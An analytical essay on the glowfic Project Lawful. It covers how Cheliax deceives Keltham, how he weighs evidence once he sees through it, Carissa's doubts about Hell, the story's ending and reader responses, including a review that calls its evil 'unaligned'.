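TV Tropes calls Keltham's attempts to uncover the Conspiracy "half-hearted or half-baked", which is fair. A sceptical reader might add that the plot required them to be. Yudkowsky writes Keltham and knows what Cheliax is, and one well-chosen trip abroad would remove the main source of suspense. In that case, the long deception would be evidence about the needs of a serial novel and wouldn't tell us much about good reasoners.

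Project Lawful gives Keltham a character that suits his behaviour. He is a teenager with a standard education, well short of the best dath ilan can produce, and the story says he is unreflective by dath ilani standards. But that statement comes much later in the story, so it could equally be a justification added for the plot or part of the original plan for his character.

The classroom scenes are mixed evidence of how alert Keltham is. With the birds, he is impressively quick to see a problem in a figure that a roomful of local people had accepted. The staff made a bad mistake with the three special girls, but luckily for Cheliax, they got away with it because Keltham was thinking about fiction.

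Carelessness can explain why Keltham takes months to look elsewhere, but a more careful person in the same fortress would have had the same staged evidence and coordinated witnesses, and no idea what "Evil" meant. Such a person probably couldn't have worked out the truth by thinking harder in the classroom, and would have insisted on leaving it. Cheliax would then have had to let a valuable guest talk to its enemies or hold him by force, and it had staged the deception to avoid both.

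## How Keltham learns the truth, and what he can trust afterwards

Cheliax keeps Keltham fooled for most of six threads. At the end of the sixth, *what the truth can destroy*, he realises what sort of country he has been working for. According to TV Tropes, this is also when he learns what people in Golarion mean by "Evil". Discovering that his hosts were lying would not necessarily have taught him this, since the Conspiracy he had imagined in class was fairly harmless.

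After Keltham sees through Cheliax's deception, Korva Tallandria, who grew up there, gives him a very long speech. She goes through the mistakes he has made over the past several months and explains what Evil involves.

Keltham has more reason to believe a member of the project's own staff if her account is harsh than if it is comforting. Anyone trying to win him back for Cheliax would play down the torture or blame it on a few bad officials.

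Magic can also help people see what they have been avoiding, but only up to a point. Owl's Wisdom, a spell that temporarily makes people wiser, leads Keltham to admit that his plan for 144 children would have failed in dath ilan. He doesn't know, and the narration reveals only much later, that when he turned 20, dath ilan would have told him it did want more people like him and offered him money to have children. It would have minded his selfishness less than he thought, because he feels things strongly and is easily made happy.

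The spell helped him be honest with himself, but it couldn't give him a fact that his government was keeping from him until he was older. A wiser Keltham in Cheliax might have stopped making excuses for what he saw, but he would still have needed somebody to tell him about the rest.

### Which mistakes he could have avoided

Keltham should have asked more about the word "Evil". He knew that his hosts called themselves Evil, and that being Evil determined where people went when they died. He could have asked each student, at different times, for ten acts that would count as Evil and ten that wouldn't. The staff could have coordinated their lies only by inventing a whole moral code that fitted the gods, the courts and the afterlives.

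He also had reason to wonder whether the women around him were free to turn him down, since they worked for a government that badly wanted him to be happy. In his defence, he came from dath ilan, where he could usually trust that a yes was sincere, and where even people who sell sex do so without shame or danger.

Keltham could hardly have guessed some of the other deceptions. He knew that Meritxell sometimes used a spell to look like someone else when she slept with him, but he didn't know that other women sometimes took her place. Queen Abrogail also arranged, without his knowledge, for him to father children with several women, including herself.

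One of Keltham's own lectures is about how people react to the possibility that they are wrong. *Keltham on Becoming more Truth-Oriented*, a post that reprints it, warns that readers who couldn't cope with losing a central belief should perhaps leave it for another time, and Keltham was in that position himself.

### The library in Osirion

Keltham goes to Osirion, the trade god Abadar's country, and spends a long session in a library there. He finds many spells that no one in Cheliax had mentioned to him. He also looks up the cult of Rovagug, the monster imprisoned inside the planet, because some of its members supposedly attacked him in Cheliax. He now has to treat nearly everything he remembers, including that attack, as unconfirmed.

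The books on religion often contradict each other. Some writers think Nethys was a man who went mad after performing a ritual to see everything, while others think he is what anyone who seeks omniscience becomes. A censor would probably have removed such contradictions, so they are weak evidence that the books are uncensored. Keltham can infer less from them about subjects on which the Osirian government has something to hide.

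Keltham soon finds suspicious gaps in the books. Irori became a god by perfecting himself, but none of his followers has done the same in at least two thousand years. In dath ilan, if one person can do something, others usually learn how. Keltham asks whether any advanced monks have disappeared without turning up in an afterlife, and learns that a few are said to have attained enlightenment and wandered off into the universe. His suspicion has some basis, since according to TV Tropes the existing gods generally don't want new ones, and a being called Achaekek exists to kill mortals who deliberately try to become gods.

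Keltham then wonders why nobody visits from other planets. There are many inhabited worlds, and a trader ought to be able to get rich by carrying spellsilver one way and diamonds the other. He suggests three explanations:

- The other worlds are disaster areas too, perhaps because the gods keep them that way.
- Their people are more advanced but don't care about anyone in Golarion.
- The gods stop them from helping.

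He asks whether anybody sees a flaw in this. The Osirians object to his calling Golarion desolate, since they think it is a pretty nice place to live. They also point out that travel between planets may be difficult, because a wizard can't simply teleport to whatever habitable world circles a given star.

This is a good objection, though it doesn't fully answer him. If Keltham and his allies made Golarion rich, they would want to send rescue missions to other worlds, and apparently nobody else has ever got that far. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited worlds, each with an independent 1% chance of having become rich and found Golarion by now. The probability that none has done so is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the lack of visitors would need explaining. But if each world's chance is only 0.1%, that probability rises to 37%, and the lack of visitors isn't surprising. Keltham has no good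 way to choose between these figures, and the chances aren't independent if travel is hard for everybody.

The conversation is still better than his classroom in Cheliax. He asks for objections and gets some, and the Osirians aren't risking torture by disagreeing with him.

### Relying on new hosts

Keltham is once again a foreigner living on the hospitality of a government that wants something from him. He expects that he may have to wipe out a large circular area of Cheliax at any time in the coming week. He probably means to do it with antimatter, which he thinks a wizard could make with the very powerful spell Wish. Osirian officials think it won't come to that. In their worst case, they send Queen Abrogail a peace treaty and tell her she has five minutes to sign or her country will be destroyed, and they expect her to sign.

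Khemet, the pharaoh of Osirion, therefore has excellent reasons to be kind to Keltham. Cheliax did too, so Keltham can't learn much about a host's honesty from kind treatment. If honest hosts would treat him kindly 95% of the time and scheming ones 90% of the time, kind treatment multiplies the odds that a host is honest by less than 1.06.

The treaty plan is better evidence. The Osirians tell Keltham how they would use him, whereas Cheliax never told him what it meant to do with his steel. They also need him to agree, because they think the threat would work only if the pharaoh really preferred destroying Cheliax to his other options and Keltham would go through with it too. If Keltham would help to make the threat and then back out, they couldn't send the messenger. He might well back out if he discovered a second deception, so lying to him would be a serious risk.

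They also tell him to take as much time as he likes. They generally advise someone in his condition to spend a long while at a monastery and not try to transform the world. A government that only wanted his knowledge would be less likely to suggest this, although a monastery in Osirion would keep him in the country. He asks for a wizardry tutor instead.

This is a sensible request, because learning magic gives him a way to check some of what he reads. With a good tutor he can learn to cast simple spells that afternoon, and he should be able to use fairly advanced scrolls within a week. If a book describes a spell that Cheliax hid, he can eventually cast it and see what happens. He can also compare the prices in the library's catalogue of magic items with what shopkeepers charge. The catalogue lists, at 35,000 gold pieces, an amulet that hides its wearer from magical searches, and it includes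 a warning that a dishonest seller would have left out: the amulet is nearly useless against powerful casters.

Keltham can't test the pharaoh's motives or the history of a war in the same way. He also can't easily tell what the Osirians have left out. Ione, who knows the project from the inside, could correct some of their claims about Cheliax, but she helped deceive him and is now selling her information to the Osirians.

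It is also unclear how gently Osirion would treat an enemy. According to Glowfic Wiki, Pilar once had to stay out of a prank involving the Osirians in case they captured her and tortured her for information. People who grew up in Cheliax might expect that of anybody, so her having to stay out is weak evidence of how Osirion treats its enemies.

Keltham could make the opposite mistake and assume that everything he heard in Cheliax was false. Whether or not Chelish women can study magic, the staff would have told him they can, so the claim is not evidence either way. If he took it as evidence that they can't, he would be wrong, because they can. He has to go back to what he would have believed without the claim and look for someone else to ask.

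Keltham's sources agree unusually well about Hell, the most important subject. Asmodeans expect devils to torture them there, and some look forward to it. Their enemies describe Hell the same way and are horrified. The two groups have little reason to coordinate their stories, so Keltham can be much surer of this than of anything only the Osirians tell him.

Keltham eventually trusts some people with a great deal. According to TV Tropes, before one very dangerous undertaking he gives a paladin of Iomedae a list of wordings for Wish that would produce weapons of different strengths. The paladins' code, unlike a Chelish contract, forbids misleading him even with true statements.

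### Is any of it real?

In the library, Keltham notices that prices no longer bother him. A cloak that resists spells costs about 90,000 gold pieces, which would once have made him want to run away screaming. Now the gold feels like money in a computer game, because he isn't sure it is real. He thinks of the region's politics as real "on this layer of reality".

Keltham can find out whether Cheliax lied about a spell by going to another library. But he can't settle whether the whole world is a simulation or a story this way, because the other library would be part of it.

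Keltham has some reason to be suspicious, since he died and woke up in a place where events often follow the conventions of fiction. He is also partly right, because according to Glowfic Wiki, Nethys knows about the story's readers and thinks their attention makes things more real. At one point Nethys arranges for something interesting to happen only if events go the way he wants, so that readers will look at that version.

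Keltham wanted his new life in Cheliax to be real because it made him happy, but after he learns about Hell, he wants the world to be unreal, because then nobody would be suffering in Hell. In *the meeting of their minds*, he remembers this as his last hope. He thought that perhaps only he, Carissa, his other possible lovers and a few more people had much "realityfluid", the story's word for what makes one mind more real than another. In that case, he ought to save something of himself rather than give up everything to mend a world that was mostly unreal.

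Keltham tried to plan for both possibilities but couldn't, because even with magic to make him wiser, he didn't understand his own mind well enough to look after both it and the world. So he chose the world, "because he wasn't that selfish, in the end". The choice makes sense even if he thought the people in Hell were probably unreal, because there were so many of them.

Before Keltham cast the intelligence-raising spell Fox's Cunning in Osirion, he was still recognisably the young man from the plane crash. Afterwards he privately hoped that some distant power had moved the real Keltham elsewhere at that moment and left only a faint copy to do the work. He tried to behave like a minor character, in case that helped.

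### What he wants now

Keltham arrived in Golarion wanting money, wives and children. In the Osirian library he is already looking for countries that might join an alliance against Cheliax and build something like dath ilan's Civilization. But defeating Cheliax would leave Hell in place. People from every country can end up there, and blowing up part of Cheliax would send many of its citizens there immediately.

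Keltham comes to think he would rather destroy everything than let the Evil afterlives continue, and he begins planning how to do it. According to TV Tropes, dath ilani fiction commonly features villains who want to end the universe because it contains too much suffering, so he must have read about people like this. Unlike many of them, he would much prefer to see Hell closed and everyone left alive.

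The gods will not give in to a threat made only to get concessions, so it matters to them whether Keltham would rather have no world than the present one. Suppose he values the present world at −100, no world at 0 and a world without Hell at +100. If the gods refuse to change anything, he is better off by his own standards if he destroys the world. Another man might value the present world at +10 and make the same demand, but he would lose by carrying out his threat, and gods who could see that would ignore him. The Osirians had applied a similar test to their treaty.

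Keltham has two reasons not to use magic to make himself mind less. He might be wrong about the world, and Pharasma, who judges the dead, might decide that he had made himself more ruthless in order to extort something from her. So he stays miserable and keeps looking for other plans.

His preference depends on a moral judgement that many people would reject. Before he met Carissa, he thought it obvious that people care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about getting the best ones. Even Carissa and Asmodia disagree about whether endless torture is worse than not existing. Keltham still thinks most people in Golarion share his priority, but he is prepared to decide for trillions of them, including those who are happy in Heaven.

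Keltham isn't sure that destroying the world would end its inhabitants' lives. He woke up somewhere else after he died, and he thinks there are strong arguments that other people would too. They might wake up in places as unpleasant for them as Golarion has been for him.

About four months after Keltham's arrival, he and Carissa agree to read each other's minds. She was reading his thoughts when they first met, and then led the effort to deceive him. Now he can read hers too, so he doesn't have to take her word for what she wants. The spell will show him what she believes, but not whether it is true. Carissa isn't sure she will be able to think freely in front of him, and decides not to force herself to.

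When Carissa's turn comes, she finds Keltham's mind more orderly than before, and sadder. She finally understands why he has been saying he isn't Keltham any more. Cheliax spent months trying to make him care less about strangers, and she now wishes he had been too selfish to destroy the world.

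## Does Hell's cruelty serve its own aims? Carissa's doubts and the end of the story

Cheliax loses Carissa as well as Keltham. She leaves for Osirion, then joins him at the base where he is planning to destroy creation. Keltham had supplied the project's knowledge and Carissa had run the deception, and the project collapses without them. Ione leaves Cheliax too. Peranza, who had told herself never to think anything again, ends up in Hell. Even Pilar, the most devout Asmodean on the staff, finishes the story on Keltham's side.

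When Cheliax gave the project a higher priority, it sent a second group of researchers, chosen more for their intelligence and less to please Keltham. In *the meeting of their minds*, he recalls that none of them seemed to be another Asmodia, who was oddly good at the mathematical parts of his lessons. So the people who mattered most were hard to replace, and Cheliax had given most of them good reasons to leave. It relied on threats to keep them, but the threats lost much of their force once those people were out of its reach.

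### What would count as a mistake

Whether Cheliax blundered depends partly on whether Asmodeus wants pain and tyranny for their own sake or as a means to useful servants.

Suppose an overseer's slaves make 100 swords a month if he leaves them alone and 80 if he flogs them every day. If he only wants swords, he should stop, because the flogging loses him 20 swords a month. If he enjoys a month of flogging as much as he would enjoy owning 30 more swords, he should carry on. But if a different whip would hurt just as much and reduce output by only five swords, keeping the old whip is a mistake in either case.

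The third case is the most useful for judging Cheliax, because it doesn't require knowing what Asmodeus wants. If officials could have caused the same suffering while giving up less, they have served him badly.

### The queen's complaint

Queen Abrogail thinks her officials make this sort of mistake all the time. In a side thread that TV Tropes quotes, she lectures a man she calls Slappy, who keeps hurting a boy for poor work. The boy doesn't improve, so Slappy gets frustrated and hurts him more.

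Abrogail grants that torture reliably produces terror and regret. But she says terror can improve someone's work only if an aqueduct runs from the "fear lake" to the "results farm". The victim has to see which actions lead to more pain and which lead to less, and he has to be able to take the ones that lead to less. Pain can keep a boy's hand moving across the paper, but if he doesn't know how to write, somebody still has to teach him.

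She has also noticed that when asked why they hurt someone, mortals talk about what the victim did, while devils talk about what they wanted to happen next. Abrogail sides with the devils, since nobody can change the past.

When Carissa was four, her school beat her for misunderstanding an instruction, which is a good example of what Abrogail is complaining about. A beating doesn't tell a child who has misunderstood an instruction what she should have done instead.

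Abrogail threatened the wizard over the Worldwound partly as an experiment. She promised him torments so artistic that his eventual owner in Hell would feel competitive about them, which ought to have worked if the problem was laziness. When the threat failed, she concluded that the wizards didn't know how to find out what to do. Keltham's lessons were about how to find things out, so they might have helped where her threats couldn't.

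She is happy to break people when the goal is terror, because terror also serves Asmodeus, and she doesn't object to useless torture as such. But it annoys her that everyone else uses the same methods whatever the goal. She often treats her own victims less harshly, because she tries not to damage anyone she wants to keep using.

Abrogail shows that a thoroughly cruel person can think clearly about cruelty. But nobody has ever understood her copious notes on the subject, and she has given up explaining. That is a serious failure in a country that has practised torture for decades. One likely reason is that it's risky for officials to tell the queen they don't understand her notes.

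### Mistakes by anyone's standards

Subirachs clearly chose the wrong punishment for Carissa by ordering her rape. The pit of venomous spiders that Abrogail suggested would have terrified her without endangering the deception. The rape was therefore a mistake whether Asmodeus wanted Carissa to work better or just to suffer.

Abrogail then wanted the same thing done to Subirachs and the man who carried out the order. By her own theory, this would be worth doing only if it taught them something they could use, such as checking with her first. She may have intended to teach them that, or she may have been as angry as Slappy.

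Abrogail made a larger mistake of her own when she secretly arranged for Keltham to father children. It probably looked like an easy way to keep something of his, but it gave a man who can make antimatter another reason to attack her country. In *the meeting of their minds*, he warns Carissa that he could tolerate a worse world for strangers than for his own children. If he has children he can't get out, he will demand more from the gods before he agrees to leave creation standing. Carissa replies that this is a strong argument for destroying Cheliax before the children have souls.

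### The price of policing thoughts

Thought policing is harder to judge, because Cheliax had no obvious substitute with fewer drawbacks. A researcher who could think freely might decide to warn Keltham. If officials stopped reading her mind, the whole deception would depend on her loyalty.

But the policing also made Keltham's methods dangerous to use, even though Cheliax was spending a great deal on his lessons. Students were punished when those methods led them to heresy, and a Chelish researcher can't know in advance which questions will do that. Suppose each honest question has a 1% chance of leading her to a forbidden thought. After 100 questions, the chance that she has avoided every forbidden thought is 0.99^100, or about 37%. She would be sensible to ask fewer questions, or to ask them without much wanting the answer.

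It got less than loyalty in return. By the time she shares her thoughts with Keltham, Carissa has gone through her beliefs and identified those that were only rationalisations she had needed to endure Cheliax and pass inspection. The officials who read her mind were right, in a sense, that she was a believer, but she had become one because they were checking. Ione changed even faster. After leaving, she underwent a ritual of atonement that made her neutral, then became Good almost immediately without further help.

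The policing prevented plots fairly well for as long as people stayed in Cheliax, but it produced Asmodeans whose faith might not survive a trip abroad. If Asmodeus values submission for its own sake, he may have found this acceptable, since people submitted to him in the meantime.

### How Carissa changes her mind

As a small child, Carissa found Hell comforting. After the beating at school, she consoled herself by thinking of all the future Carissas who could exist only if she survived, including the devil she would one day become. They would be on her side when nobody else was. She also liked that Hell was for everyone. Other societies needed their people to be good, but Hell seemed to have found a use for people who weren't.

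Her loyalty therefore depended on Hell being practical, hurting her but also making something of her. *TV Tropes* describes her coming to wonder whether Asmodeus is really more like Zon-Kuthon. Zon-Kuthon was a god of beauty and love until his preferences somehow reversed, and he now tortures people for its own sake. Followers of Asmodeus usually look down on that kind of evil as stupid.

The fate of souls in Hell gives Carissa good reason to wonder whether its cruelty is useful. Only a few souls become devils. Others suffer until they have forgotten their own names and turned into paving stones, and then go on suffering. Perhaps the stones feel nothing, and Asmodeus hides this because the sight of them is a useful deterrent. That would fit the view that Hell is cruel for practical reasons. Carissa plans to check this idea but doesn't consider it very likely, and if the stones do feel pain,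 most of that pain serves no purpose.

The number of souls also suggests that Hell isn't seeking capable servants. Keltham works out that Chelish money is backed by souls, so anyone who spends it is trading in souls, which counts as Evil. He doesn't know how many people this damns. But a Hell that wanted capable servants would have little use for a whole country's ordinary shoppers, most of whom will never become that. The best counterargument is that souls are property in Hell and have a price, so a devil might collect them as a miser collects coins, without needing to use them.

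Even other slave owners find this wasteful. Befutig Safiza Uj-alet, an efreeti (a kind of evil spirit), begs Pilar not to go to Hell. He agrees that she was made to be a slave but thinks she deserves "a more appreciative master than Asmodeus".

Carissa's later complaint is much like his. She objects to making people less than they were. "Hurting people is fine; weakening them is wrong," as she puts it. She would allow slavery in some cases, and she believes that Abrogail and Dispater, one of the rulers of Hell, were good for her in ways that kinder versions of them couldn't have been. Many of the soldiers who burn farms and kill children in Golarion's ordinary wars go to Hell, and she thinks they are Evil enough to belong there, but she wants Hell to make better use of them.

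She also thinks Asmodeus handled her badly. She would approve of serving a creator who had made her on the condition that she serve him, but Asmodeus never offered her that bargain and took her obedience for granted. "More fool he," she concludes. It is an odd mistake for a god of compacts, and because of it he lost someone who had been looking forward to an eternity in his service.

By the time Carissa and Keltham read each other's minds, she accepts that Hell has to end, because people who go there regret it. But she would happily spend decades looking for a safe way to end it, and she still thinks that being tortured in Hell is far better than ceasing to exist. So she rejects Hell without adopting Keltham's values, which makes her a better witness against it than someone who hates all cruelty and would condemn Hell however well it was run.

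She has a motive to agree with him, since he may destroy the world if they can't find common ground. But she is probably not just humouring him, because he is reading her thoughts and she disagrees with him about nearly everything else, including whether dath ilan should be allowed to keep existing.

Keltham has a harsher view of Asmodeus, whom he describes as working out what mortals like least and then doing it to them. If Keltham is right, showing Asmodeus that kinder methods get better results couldn't reform Hell, because Asmodeus isn't after those results. Asmodeus's bargain with Milani, in which he accepted fewer souls, counts somewhat against this view, but only shows that he also wants other things. Keltham and Carissa don't plan to persuade him anyway. They hope that Pharasma, the goddess who judges the dead, will name Carissa as Hell's lawful ruler in his place.

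Carissa wants her Hell to be somewhere everyone becomes the greatest thing they can be. Keltham asks whether she would still hurt people there against their will if it made them stronger. She admits she would think it was fine, but promises not to do it because many people she wants to cooperate with feel strongly about it.

### Does Hell reward competence?

The reviewer L Rudolf L thinks that Hell's hierarchy mostly rewards competence, and much in the book supports this. The high priestess and the queen are both formidable, and Carissa goes from an obscure army post to running the country's most important project within weeks. Asmodia gets authority over the deception because she is good at it, despite her dread of Hell.

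Another reader replied that the project is a poor guide to the rest of Cheliax, because it shows us the country only on its best behaviour. The project has the personal attention of the queen and the church, a hand-picked staff and more or less whatever it asks for. Its officials also have to restrain themselves, because Keltham might notice if they didn't.

The reply seems right about the country as a whole. The book shows little of Cheliax outside the project, and what it does show is less impressive. The army lost to rebels, a school beat a four-year-old for being confused, and Queen Abrogail can't find one other person who knows how to torture. Abrogail has high standards and a bad temper, so her verdict may be unfair, but she is in a better position to know than most. L Rudolf L's reading fits the top of the hierarchy better, where at least a few people have real ability.

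The project did best when it was least like the rest of Cheliax, which also makes it hard to credit Hell with the project's success. Its staff stopped whipping students for stupid answers, and Ione could tell Carissa to her face that she was wrong. TV Tropes lists Carissa as a benevolent boss, by Chelish standards. If cruelty made Cheliax effective, cutting back on it should have made the project worse.

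Plato would say he had predicted this. He held that wicked people can act together only because some justice remains among them, and the project had more of it than most Chelish institutions. He could also point to Pilar, who poses as the perfect victim to get into the hands of the leaders of rival Evil nations, and then turns them against each other. But the staff kept one complicated lie consistent for months while frightened of their superiors and of each other. If Plato can attribute every success to leftover justice, it is hard to see what evidence could count against his view.

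Kant's account fits the story better. He expected fear to hold a state of devils together for as long as obedience was each devil's safest choice. Inside the fortress it nearly always was, and Abrogail had found that turning people to stone frightened even believers who looked forward to Hell. Once Carissa and Ione could get out of reach, obedience was no longer their safest choice, and Cheliax gave them little other reason to obey. Kant also warned that his method needs powers that check each other, but nobody in Cheliax can check the queen when she decides to have a stranger's baby.

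Fuller expected the cruellest offices to make the most mistakes, and Subirachs fits that expectation almost exactly, having used the power to punish in the way most likely to wreck the state's own plan. Abrogail is his hardest case, because she is crueller than Subirachs and much more careful. But Fuller doubted whether a legal system could gradually refine its wickedness as good judges refine the law. Abrogail has refined her own cruelty, but nobody has been able to learn it from her, so it hasn't become a tradition.

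### How it ends for Hell

Keltham's plan depends on the Starstone, an object that can turn a mortal into a god. It sits in a fortress in the city of Absalom. He breaks in with antimatter bombs and uses explosions against Achaekek, the being who kills mortals for trying to become gods. No bomb can hurt Achaekek, but a large enough one can move him, and touching the Starstone can kill a god.

The god Cayden Cailean dies holding off the other gods while Keltham, Carissa and Pilar reach the stone. Long ago, the other gods had shown him a treaty and told him they would kill him unless he seemed likely to keep it. He kept it until he found something he was willing to die for. The gods had made the same mistake with him that Cheliax made with its staff. They relied on a threat that would work only while he valued his life more than anything he could gain by disobeying.

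All three mortals become gods. Keltham then shows the other gods that he can destroy creation and would really prefer that to leaving it as it is. They agree to shut down Hell, stop holding back mortal technology, and make some improvements to mortal life that take fairly few resources. Keltham puts himself into a long sleep, hoping the world will feel less alien when he wakes.

Carissa had argued for asking for less. She thought a world without Hell was already well worth keeping, and that destroying it because the gods refused some further improvement would be about as Evil as anything could be. Keltham answered that someone who accepts any offer, however small, never gets a better one. She told him that Carissas were prepared to fight the gods for the other improvements, and even to try assassinating them, as long as nobody threatened to kill everyone over it.

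Under the agreement, Hell no longer exists, so Asmodeus loses the place he had spent generations filling. Cheliax had arranged its schools, money and sex lives to send people there.

Asmodeus had prepared sensibly for an attack. According to Keltham, he worked hard to ensure that nobody could destroy the centre of his power without destroying the rest of creation too. This protects him from anyone who wants the rest to survive, which covers nearly all of his enemies, but not from someone who would rather see all of creation destroyed than let Hell continue. Keltham became such a person because of how people are treated in Hell.

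Hell's cruelty also deprived Asmodeus of his best chance of a warning. Carissa might have reported Keltham to him as soon as she realised that the plan could destroy the world. She suspects she held back partly because Asmodia was so terrified of Hell that she would rather not exist, and had once told her so. Carissa could therefore understand that a person might really want this. She had also come to think that the world would never be safe with Hell in it, because even if the gods crushed Keltham, someone like him would eventually appear.

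Keltham suspects that Hell had enemies even further away. He imagines powerful minds outside creation, each of which gains 1 point when someone arranges a piece of the world as it likes best and loses 100 when someone arranges it as it hates most. They would benefit from a pact to stop anyone who goes around doing what others hate most. They needn't be kind or care about people at all, and one of them might care only about which shapes of spiral exist.

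The pact can be worth joining even if it works badly. Suppose such a mind thinks there is only a 10% chance that its partner exists, and expects that partner to undervalue its interests by a factor of ten. Its expected protection is then about 1% of what the pact would ideally provide. Since what it fears is 100 times as bad as what it gives up is good, it still breaks even. Keltham guesses that a member of some such pact gave something up to have him dropped into Golarion, because Hell was bad enough to justify the sacrifice.

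This is Kant's nation of devils on a very large scale, with selfish creatures agreeing to a rule because each fears what would happen without it. If the theory is true, torturing people for its own sake is dangerous even for a god, who can't see everyone he is offending. But Keltham says that it isn't a good theory and that he keeps it mainly to organise his evidence. Carissa agrees that it isn't good, and suspects that most powerful minds care only about their own surroundings.

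None of this proves that Asmodeus was incoherent. He ruled Hell for a very long time, and for most of it the gods could use prophecy to foresee threats. A bet with a 99% chance of winning can still be a good bet if it loses. The authors also chose the ending, and could have had Achaekek win. The ending is better evidence of the harm cruelty did to Asmodeus, by making Keltham an enemy and Carissa a defector, than of whether he should have accepted that risk.

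### A people raised under Hell

A later glowfic, *The Chelish Constitutional Convention*, is about what happens to the Chelish themselves. Glowfic Wiki dates this large group of connected threads to 2024 and 2025. It follows on from *Pyramid Scheme*, a role-playing campaign run by lintamande in which very powerful adventurers free Cheliax after seventy years of Asmodean rule. It isn't a sequel to Project Lawful, and Keltham plays no part in its history. Hell still exists after Cheliax is freed.

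Glowfic Wiki's *The Chelish Constitutional Convention* attributes the fall of Asmodean Cheliax largely to disloyalty at the top. Lilia de Montero, the country's spymistress, had been pretending to be an Asmodean, even though the state read minds to find traitors. Her mother, who hoped to bring down House Thrune from the inside, had done the same and trained her to do it.

Hell had a similar problem. Asmodeus had made a side agreement that Mephistopheles, an archdevil who loves tricky contracts, would get Hell if Asmodeus ever failed in his treaty duty to watch for Rovagug's escape. Mephistopheles therefore made a secret contract with the adventurers, promising to make Hell less horrifying. The adventurers took Cheliax from Asmodeus, waited about six months and then attacked the rest of his watching posts. The plan worked, though it carried a small risk of letting Rovagug out, and his spawn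 did attack all over the world.

Asmodeus, the ruler of Hell, falls to a plot by his subordinate Mephistopheles, who doesn't need to break his word to carry it out. Hell's respect for contracts let the two make an agreement that both could rely on, and that agreement gave Mephistopheles a reason to ruin Asmodeus.

The adventurers also managed what Abrogail's threats couldn't, and closed the Worldwound, or more exactly moved it to another plane.

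After winning, they call a convention to write a constitution, largely because one of them, the wizard Élie Cotonnet, is a committed republican. Most Chelish people don't understand what is happening or what a constitutional convention is. Very few can remember anything but Asmodean rule, since somebody who was ten when it began would now be eighty. The old government had also forbidden its subjects to put any other god first.

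A different glowfic, *troublemakers in the hills*, suggests another difficulty, that people under Asmodean rule may only pretend to be devout. It describes a girl who shares the name Asmodia with the project's researcher and grows up herding goats in a village under Asmodean rule. Her brothers are called Thraxus and Infirius. The names are meant to impress the priest who checks on the village's devotion, and everyone hopes he will be satisfied quickly and leave. When Asmodia is old enough to understand who Asmodeus is, and already good at pretending, she asks her parents for a second name to use at home. They refuse because they don't think a name is worth the risk that she might slip up in front of the wrong person.

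Asmodia's family has kept its own opinions, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to free such a village. But the villagers have learned to work out what a visiting official wants to hear and say it convincingly. If a delegate asked them what rights they wanted in the new constitution, they would probably try to guess what answer the delegate wanted.

Two of Cheliax's neighbours, Galt and Andoran, give some idea of what might follow. Both belonged to Asmodean Cheliax until they broke away about fifteen years before the convention. In Galt, the revolutionaries set up a republic and then turned on each other. They executed many people with magical guillotines that keep a victim's soul from reaching any afterlife. They had first meant this as a mercy to those bound for Hell. A ruler modelled on Napoleon eventually took over. Andoran became a stable republic that fiercely opposes slavery.

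Galt had been as Asmodean as the rest of Cheliax, so an upbringing under Hell evidently doesn't determine how a people will govern itself. Andoran did have one large advantage, an archmage who makes other countries reluctant to invade. Cheliax now has several powerful wizards on its side, so it may have a better chance than Galt did.

Cheliax's new rulers still keep secrets, and they have told almost nobody about the contract with Mephistopheles. The new queen, Catherine de Litran, has a plausible claim to the old throne, but an ancient archmage named Alfirin possesses her body and has consumed nearly all of her mind. The other adventurers found out, decided they could work with Alfirin and kept quiet. They have since found a way to let what is left of Catherine talk occasionally to the few people who know. The delegates designing a free government think their queen is Catherine.

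## What readers and researchers have made of intelligent evil, 2022 to 2026

On 31 January 2022, when the story was still in progress and readers didn't yet know what would happen to Hell, Eric Herboso posted a long Goodreads review of its first thread, Yudkowsky's *Mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. He was tired of books whose characters overlook obvious clues so that the plot can continue, and he thought the adults of Cheliax act as people with their knowledge and desires should. He disliked the amount of sex so much that he wanted to warn people off the book, but he gave it five stars.

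LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, later held its annual vote on posts from 2022, including the one that announced the story. One voter gave the post +9, mainly because Keltham's efforts had taught them what to ask about an unfamiliar civilisation. The same voter most disliked the "highly adversarial deceptive analysis" in every interaction, a skill they found distasteful and didn't want to acquire.

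This is a fair complaint. A reader who spends months with Asmodia learns to treat every remark as a possible leak, and that habit would serve most people badly, since a librarian who says a book is out on loan is nearly always telling the truth. Still, Project Lawful could hardly show a conspiracy from the inside without this kind of suspicion.

Other readers admired the villains for much the same reason. One praised the story for showing how people with a very strange and evil ideology could have an "at least seemingly consistent worldview" and still be human. In September 2024 a reader who had finished the story wrote on Goodreads that Carissa was convincing enough to weaken their fear of suffering and their belief that reducing it comes first. Carissa thinks that being tortured in Hell is far better than ceasing to exist. A reader in no danger of Hell may find that easier to accept than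 Asmodia does, but Carissa's arguments are clearly more than a straw man.

Of 51 people who rated the first thread on Goodreads, 40 gave it four or five stars. But people who dislike a very long book tend to stop reading, and many of them never rate it. One podcaster had spent 16 months analysing another novel, 1.6 million words long, and tried to do the same with this one. He gave up after 200,000 words, about a ninth of the way through. He liked the mathematics but thought the plot took roughly ten times as many words to advance as an ordinary novel's.

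### Evil as "unaligned"

L Rudolf L's review appeared at the end of December 2024, and LessWrong emailed it to about 30,000 people. He wrote that evil in the book is "not dumb or insane, but just 'unaligned'". AI researchers call a system unaligned when its goals differ from the ones people want it to have. In his reading, incompetence annoys the queen and the high priestess more than disloyalty does, and Hell pursues tyranny, slavery and pain as intelligently as other people pursue things they value. Some readers thought he overrated Cheliax's competence, but his point about goals doesn't depend on how well the country is run.

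The word "unaligned" is useful because it stops readers from assuming that a villain must have made a mistake. It also covers two very different kinds of enemy. Most writing about dangerous AI concerns the first kind, such as an agent that wants paperclips. That agent might demolish a town for its iron, but it would leave the town alone if somebody offered it richer ore elsewhere. Hell is the second kind. A devil who wants the townspeople to suffer has no use for the ore. He might give them up for something he wants more, as Asmodeus did in his bargain with Milani, but their suffering is part of what he values.

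The review also reached a forum whose members are hostile to Yudkowsky's circle. L Rudolf L had praised Yudkowsky's intelligent characters, and blakestacey replied that "intelligent" meant "insufferable". L Rudolf L had also compared the book to *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which blakestacey described as a story about abuse whose author thought she was writing about kink. That criticism fits Project Lawful less well, because its authors knew that much of what they were writing was abuse. Iarwain's announcement shows this by warning of bad practices meant to get people damned.

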